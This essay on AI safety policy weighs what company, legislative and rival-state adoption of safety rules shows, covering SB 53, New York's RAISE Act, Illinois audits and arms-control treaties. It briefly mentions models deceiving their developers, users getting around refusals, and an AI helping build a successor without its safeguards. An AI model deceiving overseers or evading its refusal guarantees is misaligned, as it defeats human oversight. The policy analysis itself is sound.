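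Anthropic voluntarily postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said it would try waiting 14 days before using new frontier models in research on better ones. That wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. The shorter wait may be sensible, since a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, but it also means Anthropic hasn't yet shown it would accept the delay its own proposal would impose.

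Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose by about 8% that day, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). This is weak evidence that investors did not expect the proposals and the delay to cost the company much, because it is one day's trading in a newly listed company whose shares had been moving with those of other AI companies.

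Bullock praised Amodei's essay but said he would judge Anthropic by its lobbying. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reprinted his remark that the company had used its influence to support only one federal bill, which did few of the things the essay recommended. He proposed that someone write the bill Amodei described and ask Anthropic whether the company would support it, and he predicted that it would keep opposing strong laws in practice.

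His test is good because it would separate two explanations of the October draft. If Anthropic wanted strong rules but misjudged what Congress would accept, it should welcome a stronger bill now that Congress has changed. If it mainly wanted protection from state laws and the White House, it should find reasons to object. By early December nobody could say which it would do, because Trahan had published only a summary.

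### OpenAI and the states

OpenAI had also proposed national rules in June, eight days before Anthropic's framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified how the rules would override state laws far more fully than how danger would be measured, what the thresholds would be or which bodies would assess models. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

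OpenAI's call for mandatory rules went further than the White House accord because Congress could attach penalties to such rules. But a national rule could also greatly benefit OpenAI. Mowshowitz wrote that by October eight states were suing the company and asking a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. A federal law that prevented states from suspending models might remove that threat, depending on whether it applied to cases already under way. OpenAI's support for mandatory regulation therefore doesn't by itself show that it is volunteering for a burden, because it might be exchanging a large and unpredictable burden for a smaller one.

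### Cheaper competitors with open weights

Some critics think American companies warn about AI risk to protect themselves from competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best are Chinese and cost much less to use than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that these models were a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told the site that the timing of American calls to slow down was "very suspicious". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, a group that campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

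Loke believes the companies have both safety concerns and commercial worries, and von Thun thinks many of their views are sincere. The danger the companies describe is also real in one respect, because a developer can't take back a model after releasing its weights, even if other people undo its refusal training.

Whether a company's support for a rule is self-interested depends on the rule. A law that requires only American companies to test their models raises their costs but not those of their Chinese competitors, so supporting it goes against their interest. A law restricting open-weight models would instead help companies that keep their weights private, by limiting their competitors. Tighter limits on selling chips to China would also help American AI developers. Amodei asked Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, arguing that a secure American lead would give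 companies room to be careful. That could be true, but the lost sales would fall on companies such as Nvidia, not on Anthropic, while Anthropic's Chinese competitors would find it harder to train good models. Because Anthropic would benefit, the case for the controls has to rest on evidence other than its support.

That case includes a prediction that American companies would use a longer lead to slow down. A rule could require them to do so, and Amodei proposes combining such a rule with the longer lead. If Congress passed the chip bills but not the waiting period, the companies would have the lead without the duty that was supposed to justify it.

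### When companies resist

The 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 shows why opposition to a rule doesn't prove that the rule is good, even if support can come from self-interest.

The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut down models they controlled. The state's attorney general could have sued them if a model caused catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI said Congress should handle such risks, while Meta, which gives away the weights of its models, argued that the bill would discourage open release. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill. Governor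 Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

The companies' resistance is good evidence that they expected the bill to restrict them. Suppose a company opposes 80% of the rules that would cost it a lot and 10% of the rest, regardless of whether the rules prevent harm. An observer who thinks a rule is 50% likely to be costly should raise that to 89% if the company opposes it. The opposition is evidence that the rule prevents harm only if she already believes that costly rules prevent harm more often than cheap ones. Companies would also oppose a law that made every engineer spend hours a day filling in forms, even if the forms made no one safer.

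Opponents of a rule may not even be bound by it. Many of the bill's opponents were investors and founders of start-ups too small for it to cover. They may have feared that lawmakers would extend it later, or that large companies would stop sharing models that start-ups relied on. Others opposed it on principle. Opposition from people a rule doesn't bind isn't evidence that the rule is demanding.

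Newsom questioned whether SB 1047 would reduce risk, and the companies' opposition couldn't settle that question. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that concentrates on disclosure, and Anthropic endorsed it. SB 53's easier passage is some evidence that it demanded less, but an enacted disclosure law may still do more good than a stricter bill that failed.

### Working out a company's net position

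A rule can be good even if it benefits a company that supports it. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits on them, and it stood to sell the substitutes. The limits were a good idea, and the ozone layer has started to recover. If only rules that hurt every company in an industry were acceptable, very few would pass.

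Amodei similarly writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies became more interested in a practice after losing a few recruits over it. So by his own account, some of Anthropic's safety measures help it hire. He thinks this is why they spread, and he may be right. The hiring benefit also means that an observer shouldn't treat these measures as pure sacrifice.

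If a company gains from a rule it supports, we should give its support less weight and judge the rule on the evidence about the rule itself. But if the company gains from one particular clause, that clause needs its own justification. Examples are the requirement to clean the smoke from coal that is already clean and a clause that stops states from suspending a dangerous model.

An observer can judge how much a company's support for a rule is worth as evidence by estimating the company's net position, which combines its own cost, its gain from its rivals' costs, and the cost of the rule it would otherwise face. Suppose a federal testing law would cost a developer $50 million a year and bring it $10 million in profit from customers of harder-hit competitors. Without that law, there is an even chance that states will pass stricter laws costing it $120 million a year, for an expected cost of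 $60 million.

| Effect on the developer each year | Federal law overrides state laws | States can go further |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the federal law | −$50 million | −$50 million |
| Profit gained from competitors | +$10 million | +$10 million |
| Expected state costs avoided | +$60 million | $0 |
| Net position | +$20 million | −$40 million |

The figures are invented and assume that the federal and state duties don't overlap. The developer would run the same tests under either version of the law, but only its support for the version that lets states go further goes against its interest. An outsider who couldn't estimate any of the amounts could still learn a lot from the clause on state laws.

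The expected cost of backing a bill also depends on its chance of passing. If the version without the override has a one in ten chance, the developer expects to lose only $4 million a year by backing it, and the good publicity may be worth more than that. At the December panel, neither a Utah legislator nor a privacy advocate expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year, and Schruers doubted that any law would be very comprehensive. Amodei's call for a federal floor therefore had a fairly low expected cost when he made it. Supporting Trahan's bill in committee, with lobbyists and a public letter, would cost Anthropic more, especially if other developers were offering to help her win votes in exchange for the override.

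## Adoption by legislators and regulators

Lawmakers don't pay for the tests and audits they demand of frontier developers, so they have less reason than the developers to prefer rules that require little. In the worked example, when the observer didn't know what a proposal would cost the firm, the firm's adoption lowered her estimate from 0.40 to 0.32 and a regulator's adoption raised it to 0.50.

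Those figures are for a regulator who is 1.5 times as likely to adopt a proposal that works as one that doesn't. Real officials may be less discerning. If passing something helps an official's career, she might adopt 60% of working proposals and 55% of useless ones. Her adoption would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, and the observer's estimate that the proposal works would rise only from 0.40 to 0.42.

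### What officials gain and what they lack

Officials can gain authority, credit and protection from blame by adopting a safety proposal. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to write rules for frontier developers, and charges the large developers for its running costs. The department therefore gets new staff and powers at almost no cost to the state budget.

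Governors also get credit for signing AI safety laws. Gavin Newsom called California's SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. When JB Pritzker signed a similar law in Illinois, he said that many in Congress were "captive to special interests". The governors may well be right about their laws, but they would have taken the credit even if the laws did nothing.

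Fear of blame is harder to see because it shows up mostly in how legislators vote. After a disaster, voters are much more likely to blame legislators for failing to act than for passing a useless rule. In July 2002, weeks after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to billions of dollars of false accounting, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company audits, by 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. Economists still argue about whether the law was worth its cost, but a member who had doubts at the time had nothing to gain by voting no. A lopsided vote for an AI safety law can likewise mean that legislators were afraid to oppose it.

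Legislators can also pass a rule without funding its enforcement. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a summary for California's senators before their final vote, reported that the state's Department of Justice needed eight more staff, at about $2 million a year, and couldn't do the work without new money. The bill provided none. A later budget may have provided the money, but legislators didn't have to commit it when they voted for the bill.

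Most officials also lack technical staff and access to the models. Britain's AI Security Institute has more of both than most, because it tests frontier models before release. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that the institute can't make a developer hand over a model, change it or delay its release. If a developer refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament. By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration sees evidence on a medical device before it goes on sale, and can withdraw authorisation afterwards. An FDA reviewer who asks for a new kind of test has probably seen devices that needed it, while a state legislator who votes on a frontier AI bill has usually seen neither the model nor its test results.

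After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom convened a working group led by three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency from developers, incident reporting and stronger whistleblower protection, and SB 53 follows it closely. SB 53 is therefore better evidence for the measures it contains than a bill that legislators had drafted alone. But the experts recommended disclosure partly because outsiders knew so little, so the experts themselves couldn't yet say which safeguards worked.

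### Regulatory capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise ask for it from those who have it, often the dominant technology companies. This risks regulatory capture, in which an interest group shapes what the government does to suit itself.

The economist George Stigler argued in his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries commonly obtain regulation for their own benefit. Each company in an industry has a lot at stake, so companies organise, while each consumer loses a little and may not notice. An industry can supply politicians with the votes and money they need, and in return they can keep out its competitors. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board hadn't let in a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. He also compared the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early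 1930s, when railways wanted to restrict trucking. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers used many of them, and where the railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

The state AI laws don't fit this pattern well, because their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and so do little to keep new companies out. Capture may instead produce weak rules. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen said that companies exert influence by setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned advocacy. These are impressions, and the interviews couldn't show how much any rule had changed.

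In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee examined over 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses had asked for, but not in the direction other groups had asked for. This doesn't prove regulatory capture, because businesses may have submitted better technical arguments, but an observer should still expect final rules to lean towards business.

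Capture also need not involve corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. An official who learns about AI mostly from developers' engineers will tend to see the problems those engineers see. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) raises a related worry about "legal endogeneity", where the ways companies choose to comply come to define what the law requires. SB 53 openly allows this, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer decides which thresholds the framework contains.

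If a legislature enacts companies' suggestions unchanged, its adoption adds little evidence beyond the companies' own adoption. An observer therefore needs to know what the legislature did with the suggestions.

### What a law can show that a company policy can't

Legislatures keep a public record of the arguments against a bill, which companies seldom do for their own policies. The Senate analysis of SB 53 lists eight business groups that opposed it, including TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance. It also prints the objections of the Chamber of Progress, another technology group, which readers can check against the enacted text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

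The Chamber of Progress objected that the bill identified frontier models by an arbitrary training cost of $100 million, but the enacted law uses the amount of computation instead. The Chamber also objected to the burden on start-ups, but only developers above the revenue threshold have to publish a framework. Its objection that "catastrophic risk" was vague is stronger. The law sets figures for deaths and damage, which Anthropic later borrowed for its draft bill, but people can still disagree about whether a risk is "foreseeable and material". Two of the three objections therefore mostly no longer applied by the time the bill passed, which is a modest point in the law's favour.

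But the analysis's list of supporters and opponents has gaps. It includes no frontier developers, even though Anthropic had endorsed the bill that week. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed the bill. A company can therefore oppose a bill through its trade association without doing so in its own name.

Votes can also mislead when a bill is later amended. California's Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, before Assembly amendments added the duty to publish safety frameworks. The Senate passed the amended bill by 29 to 8 in September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The unanimous vote is therefore not evidence of support for the framework duty.

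A law can also penalize companies for breaking a rule, but SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is only 0.005% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion. Its whistleblower protections may matter more, because a developer can't be fined for a violation nobody discovers. The law bars developers from punishing employees who handle safety risks for reporting a violation to the attorney general. If such an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Few voluntary pledges give staff comparable protection.

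### From company practice to legal duty

| Law | Taken from company practice | Added by lawmakers | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, September 2025 | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Fines, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Eight business groups |
| RAISE Act, New York, December 2025 | The same, in California's wording | Incident reports within 72 hours, an oversight office that developers pay for | An industry-backed political fund |
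| SB 315, Illinois, July 2026 | The same | Annual independent audits | TechNet |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California, September 2026 | Voluntary outside assessment | A register of auditors, rules on their independence | Business Software Alliance |

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. Leading developers' frameworks already covered most of them. A developer can meet the duty to report on a new model by publishing a system card, as many companies already did. The groups that sponsored the bill told senators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They meant this as reassurance, but it is also strong evidence that the law required little of the most careful developers. It required more of companies that had published nothing,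 and it stopped the others from quietly abandoning what they had been doing voluntarily.

When the legislature passed SB 53, it left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, audits, and ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. A developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not count unless it met another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

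New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the new text borrowed California's definitions of the developers it covers. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gained the new oversight office.

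Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had announced a campaign against Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, who was running for Congress. Eight days before Hochul signed, President Trump had also ordered federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws. Defying Trump probably did Hochul little harm with voters, since she was a Democrat seeking re-election in a state he had lost three times.

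Illinois added the most demanding new duty. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether it has complied. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

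TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said legislators had looked for firms that could do the audits and found both small specialists and large accounting firms, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. This is better evidence that audits are workable than a developer's signature is, but it comes from the bill's sponsor, and the available auditors may not agree on what to measure.

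OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Legislators amended it to meet concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and the advocacy group Secure AI. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor and how to protect confidential information, and delayed the start by a year. They reflect influence, but this looks different from capture because the audit survived and a group that wanted strict rules had also asked for changes.

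Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, described its main weakness in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer could pass and still release something risky. Wisor had good reason to praise the law, so his criticism deserves extra weight.

California's two audit laws regulate auditors and don't require any developer to hire one. AB 1405 sets up a register, and from 2029 only registered auditors may check whether an AI system meets state law, though they may not review their own earlier work. SB 813 creates an optional higher grade of auditor, which the state designates after checking the auditor's expertise. If a company is sued over harm from an AI model, an audit under SB 813 is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it, according to Mondaq's *California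 Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance opposed both bills because they would create California-specific rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI announced its support on the day Newsom signed them, too late to affect the outcome. The laws also required nothing of developers and offered those expecting lawsuits some help in court. OpenAI's endorsement is therefore very weak evidence that the laws are good.

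### How far lawmakers relied on the companies

The legislature gave its reasons for SB 53 in sixteen opening findings. One was that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public. The legislature concluded that reporting had to be compulsory.

The legislature used company adoption fairly carefully as evidence. The frameworks' existence shows that developers can write them, and the gaps show that some won't unless the law requires it. The legislature didn't claim that adoption proved the frameworks reduce harm, and it also found that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The sponsors' letter similarly cited the companies' own warnings about their models to show danger, and their voluntary commitments to show that the duties would be light.

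New York's findings repeat this one almost word for word, with "disclosures" in place of "reporting" in the last sentence. The Illinois act has no findings between its title and its definitions. At the signing, Didech explained his reasons by citing a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired, an attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos to the public, which he treated as evidence of danger.

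### One judgement counted three times

California, New York and Illinois now have laws requiring safety frameworks. The three laws are separate pieces of evidence for the idea only if the legislatures judged it independently. Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.40 that the idea works, and each state's adoption has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the judgments were independent, her odds would go from 0.67 to 1, then 1.5, then 2.25, which is a probability of 0.69. If New York and Illinois would have enacted anything that California enacted, whether or not the idea works, their adoptions add no evidence, and she should stay at the 0.50 she reached after California's.

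Later states probably copy California to some extent and judge for themselves to some extent. In the worked example, a regulator adopts 40% of working proposals and about 27% of useless ones. Suppose a later state copies California half the time and judges for itself the other half. It would then adopt 70% of the working proposals that California had adopted and 63% of the useless ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Adoption by two such states would raise the observer's probability that the proposal works from 0.50 to 0.55.

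New York's legislature passed its own bill three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the state's adoption is stronger evidence than the matching text of the two laws suggests. The bill reflected a judgement that developers should have to write and follow safety plans. That judgement was only partly independent, because legislators in both states drew on the same company frameworks. But New York's adoption doesn't support the final wording, which the state chose mainly to match California's law.

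A later state could add information by waiting to see how the first law worked. But Illinois passed its bill in May 2026, when California's SB 53 had been in effect only since January and California's first annual summary of incidents wasn't due until January 2027, so Illinois legislators couldn't have learned much from California's experience. Some states copy because a developer can follow one set of rules more easily than three, which is a good reason but has nothing to do with evidence. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois committee that the states' aligned rules could create "a de facto national direction of travel".

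Treating a company's adoption and a regulator's as independent evidence can also count the same evidence twice. If the observer doesn't know what a proposal costs, the firm's adoption lowers her probability that it works to 0.32. If a regulator then adopts the proposal only because the firm did, her probability should stay at 0.32. If the regulator judges for itself, its adoption has a likelihood ratio of about 1.35 instead of 1.5, because the firm's adoption suggests that the proposal is cheap, and the regulator in the worked example adopts useless proposals more often when they are cheap. That raises her probability to 0.39, very close to where it started. So a company practice that becomes law may be no more likely to work than the observer thought before either adoption, though the law will still do more to make companies follow it.

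### Repeal and refusal

Someone who counts adoptions as evidence for a rule has to count refusals as evidence against it. The Illinois law includes annual audits but SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed for them in both. With the worked example's figures, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of about 0.82, so one adoption and two refusals nearly cancel out and leave the observer's probability at 0.40. Counting only Illinois would put it at 0.50.

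An official's refusal is weaker evidence about a proposal if the official would probably have refused whether or not it worked. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Six months earlier, the Republican platform had promised to repeal it. If Trump would have revoked the order 97% of the time if its rules worked and 98% of the time if they didn't, the revocation lowers the observer's estimate that they work from 0.40 by less than half a percentage point. Biden's signature is also somewhat weaker evidence because he issued the order without a hearing or a vote, which made it easy to repeal.

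The Trump administration's later objections mostly concern who should regulate and how many sets of rules there should be. The December 2025 order directed agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", and objected to having 50 discordant state regimes, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This objection weakens as states copy each other's laws, although copying also makes each new law weaker evidence. When Trump and the companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, he said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", as Alaska Native News reported. He may believe that self-policing works better than law, but he gave no evidence comparing them, and he had opposed AI legislation all along.

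Newsom's record is more informative because he has both signed and refused AI safety bills. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required audits and a means of shutdown. He signed the milder SB 53 in 2025 and the two audit laws in 2026. On 18 September 2026 he ordered the state to speed up the audit laws and asked for recommendations on putting auditors inside frontier developers and requiring a verified "kill switch". His 2024 veto was therefore not a lasting judgement against audits or shutdown requirements.

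A run of incidents had given Newsom new evidence that shutdown mechanisms might be needed, so he had an honest reason to reconsider. The incidents had also made AI safety more popular, and people often mention him as a presidential candidate. Six days before Newsom's order, Amodei had proposed putting outside evaluators inside companies, so the order may be another case of a company's idea moving quickly into a government's plans. According to Mondaq, the state must publish its criteria for designating auditors by May 2027. Newsom's term ends in January, so his successor will have to carry out the order he gets credit for.

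## Agreement by opponents and rival states

An adversarial adopter, such as a critic, a competitor or a distrustful state, adopts a proposal despite having an ongoing reason to refuse it, whereas a governor risks little by adopting an idea that is already popular.

A rival's agreement can be strong evidence for a proposal because a rival has a motive to look for flaws that a friend might not. It can also refuse without embarrassment, because nobody expects it to agree. But a rival may also sign because the rule restricts the other side more, or because it expects to cheat without being caught.

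### Which side does the rule favour?

Suppose a group of scientists proposes that two hypothetical rival states, Arden and Belmar, limit the size of their AI training runs. The limit might treat them alike, or it might favour one of them, such as a state that gets more out of each run. An observer makes these guesses:

| The limit | Her prior | Chance Arden signs | Chance Belmar signs |
|---|---|---|---|
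| treats both alike | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| favours Arden | 25% | 80% | 5% |
| favours Belmar | 25% | 5% | 80% |

If she hears only that Belmar has signed, her probability that the limit favours Arden falls to 3%, her probability that it favours Belmar rises to 48%, and her probability that it treats both alike barely changes. If Arden then also signs, having judged the limit for itself, her probability that it treats both alike rises to 80%.

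One rival's signature mostly shows that the rule doesn't hurt that rival, so we need both rivals' signatures to conclude that the rule is fair. A fair rule may still be useless, since two rivals can easily agree to a treaty that requires nothing of either.

The same caution applies to competing companies. According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei's September call to pace frontier development. Musk's company xAI competes with Anthropic, but a company with weaker models gains time to catch up if the leaders slow down.

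### A treaty without inspectors

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty has no inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet government also signed, but it expanded its programme. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that worked on weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

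In 1979 more than 60 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. The dispute lasted until the 1990s, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible and researchers showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

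The Soviet Union had good reason to sign the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty discouraged other countries from building the weapons, and a state that intended to cheat gave up almost nothing by signing. The Soviet signature was therefore not an agreement against interest.

### A treaty with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles and could visit declared sites at short notice. American inspectors also monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for 13 years.

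The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but it also gained from the treaty. American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory in around ten minutes, while the Soviet missiles that the treaty banned couldn't reach most of the United States.

The American side's sincerity was also in some doubt. When President Reagan proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981, some of his officials expected Moscow to refuse, and it did. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and accepted both the ban and strict inspections, the Americans retreated from their demand to inspect any site at any time, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right in the United States. A party can propose a demanding rule at little risk if it is confident that its rival will reject it.

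The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. By then other countries had to rely on intelligence they mostly couldn't examine themselves.

### What inspection adds to a signature

Suppose an observer thinks a rival state is equally likely to intend to keep a ban or to cheat on it. Without inspections, she expects either kind of state to sign 80% of the time, so a signature doesn't change her estimate. With inspections, she expects an honest state to sign 60% of the time, since some honest states dislike having foreigners in their laboratories, and a cheating state to sign only 10% of the time. A signature then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises her confidence that the state is honest from 50% to 86%.

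Inspections therefore make a signature more informative before any inspector arrives. They also catch some cheats afterwards and let honest states prove their honesty.

A refusal to accept inspections is weaker evidence, because honest states often refuse too. With the same figures, a refusal lowers her confidence to about 31%. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspectors would miss secret programmes while exposing companies' trade secrets and American research on defences. An AI developer could make much the same argument against inspections of its models.

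Some agreements between rivals work without inspectors. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea, and dangerous encounters became less common. Both navies wanted to avoid collisions, and a captain could see for himself if the other side broke the rules.

AI is closer to biology than to missiles because the same data centre can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, just as the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. Inspectors can count chips and measure a site's electricity use, so a treaty that limits the size of training runs would be easier to verify than one that bans models with certain abilities.

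### Thinking less of a plan because of who offered it

Observers can also dismiss a good idea because an opponent suggested it, which the Stanford psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger called reactive devaluation. In the 1980s, they and their colleagues asked Americans about a plan for both superpowers to halve their long-range nuclear weapons at once and make further cuts later. Among those told that the plan came from Reagan, 90% thought it would favour the United States or treat both sides evenly. The share was 80% among those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% among those told it came from Gorbachev.

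In a 2002 study by Ifat Maoz and colleagues, Israeli Jews read a real peace plan written by the Israeli government. Those told that it came from the Palestinians rated it lower than those told that it came from their own government.

Part of this drop is a sensible inference, since Gorbachev presumably wouldn't have offered a plan that was bad for the Soviet Union. But if we treat the percentages as one person's confidence, a fall from 80% to 44% is reasonable only if she thinks Gorbachev was about five times as likely to offer the plan if it was bad for the United States as if it wasn't. That ratio seems too high for a plan that required both sides to cut by the same proportion.

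The discount in the Israeli experiment is harder to justify because the participants could read the plan, and its text should have mattered more to them than its author's name. Neither experiment separates the bias from the reasonable part of the discount. Rating a plan in a survey is also easier than negotiating one, so it's hard to say how much better diplomats do.

This bias can also make people think less of their own side's proposal once a rival accepts it. If Belmar signs Arden's draft, some people in Arden will conclude that their negotiators gave too much away.

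Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, voiced a similar suspicion at a forum in Hong Kong after Amodei and Altman published essays about the speed of AI progress. He said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful figures with vested interests, Free Press Journal reports. He had some reason for suspicion, because a worldwide slowdown could preserve the American companies' lead.

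But Gong also cited civil aviation as an industry where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and he urged mandatory incident reporting. Amodei had compared AI to aeroplanes in June, and Anthropic's October draft bill would require developers to report serious incidents. Gong's support for incident reporting is better evidence than Anthropic's in one respect, because he had no reason to help an American company he distrusts. The evidence would be stronger still if China required its own developers to report incidents.

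### Making restraint believable

A state with good intentions still has to persuade its rivals of them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an extreme case, in which the United States might acquire AI so powerful that it could threaten the survival of other states. Patell and Guest doubt that such dominance is technically possible, but a rival might fear it enough to start a war to prevent it. They therefore ask how the United States could credibly commit not to threaten its adversaries' existence, even if it had the means.

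Patell and Guest identify two general problems with costly signals. A cost that seems large today may seem trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and more powerful. A state's aims can also change, because new leaders take over or because power changes the existing ones. An adversary might correctly believe that today's American government is peaceful and still fear the next one.

Spending money up front is even weaker evidence of a state's intentions than it is in the company cases, because an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from appearing peaceful. Suppose avoiding a war is worth $1 trillion to a restrained state and $5 trillion to an aggressive one, which also keeps its chance to dominate everyone else. Both would pay $500 billion to reassure their rivals, so the payment wouldn't distinguish them. Only the aggressive state would pay $2 trillion. Patell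 and Guest make the same objection to costs that a state pays over time whatever it does later.

The problem could also affect an agreement between AI companies to pause training. A developer that secretly plans to keep training gains more from its competitors' pause than one that plans to stop, so it may be the most eager to sign. Eagerness to join an unverified pause is therefore poor evidence that a company will comply with it.

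A public promise at least gives a government something to lose by breaking it. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Other countries would also have less power to punish a state that had become dominant. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about deposits that a state would get back if it kept its word and forfeit if it didn't. However, the deposit would have to outweigh an enormous temptation to break the agreement, and governments have little experience with such arrangements.

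They also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make the harmful act very difficult or impossible. For example, a government could ensure that its AI systems always refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. Nobody can yet make a model refuse that reliably, and users keep finding ways around refusals. Even if the guarantee worked, the system might help build a successor that lacked it. Rivals would also have to verify that the systems they knew about were safe and that no others existed, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States.

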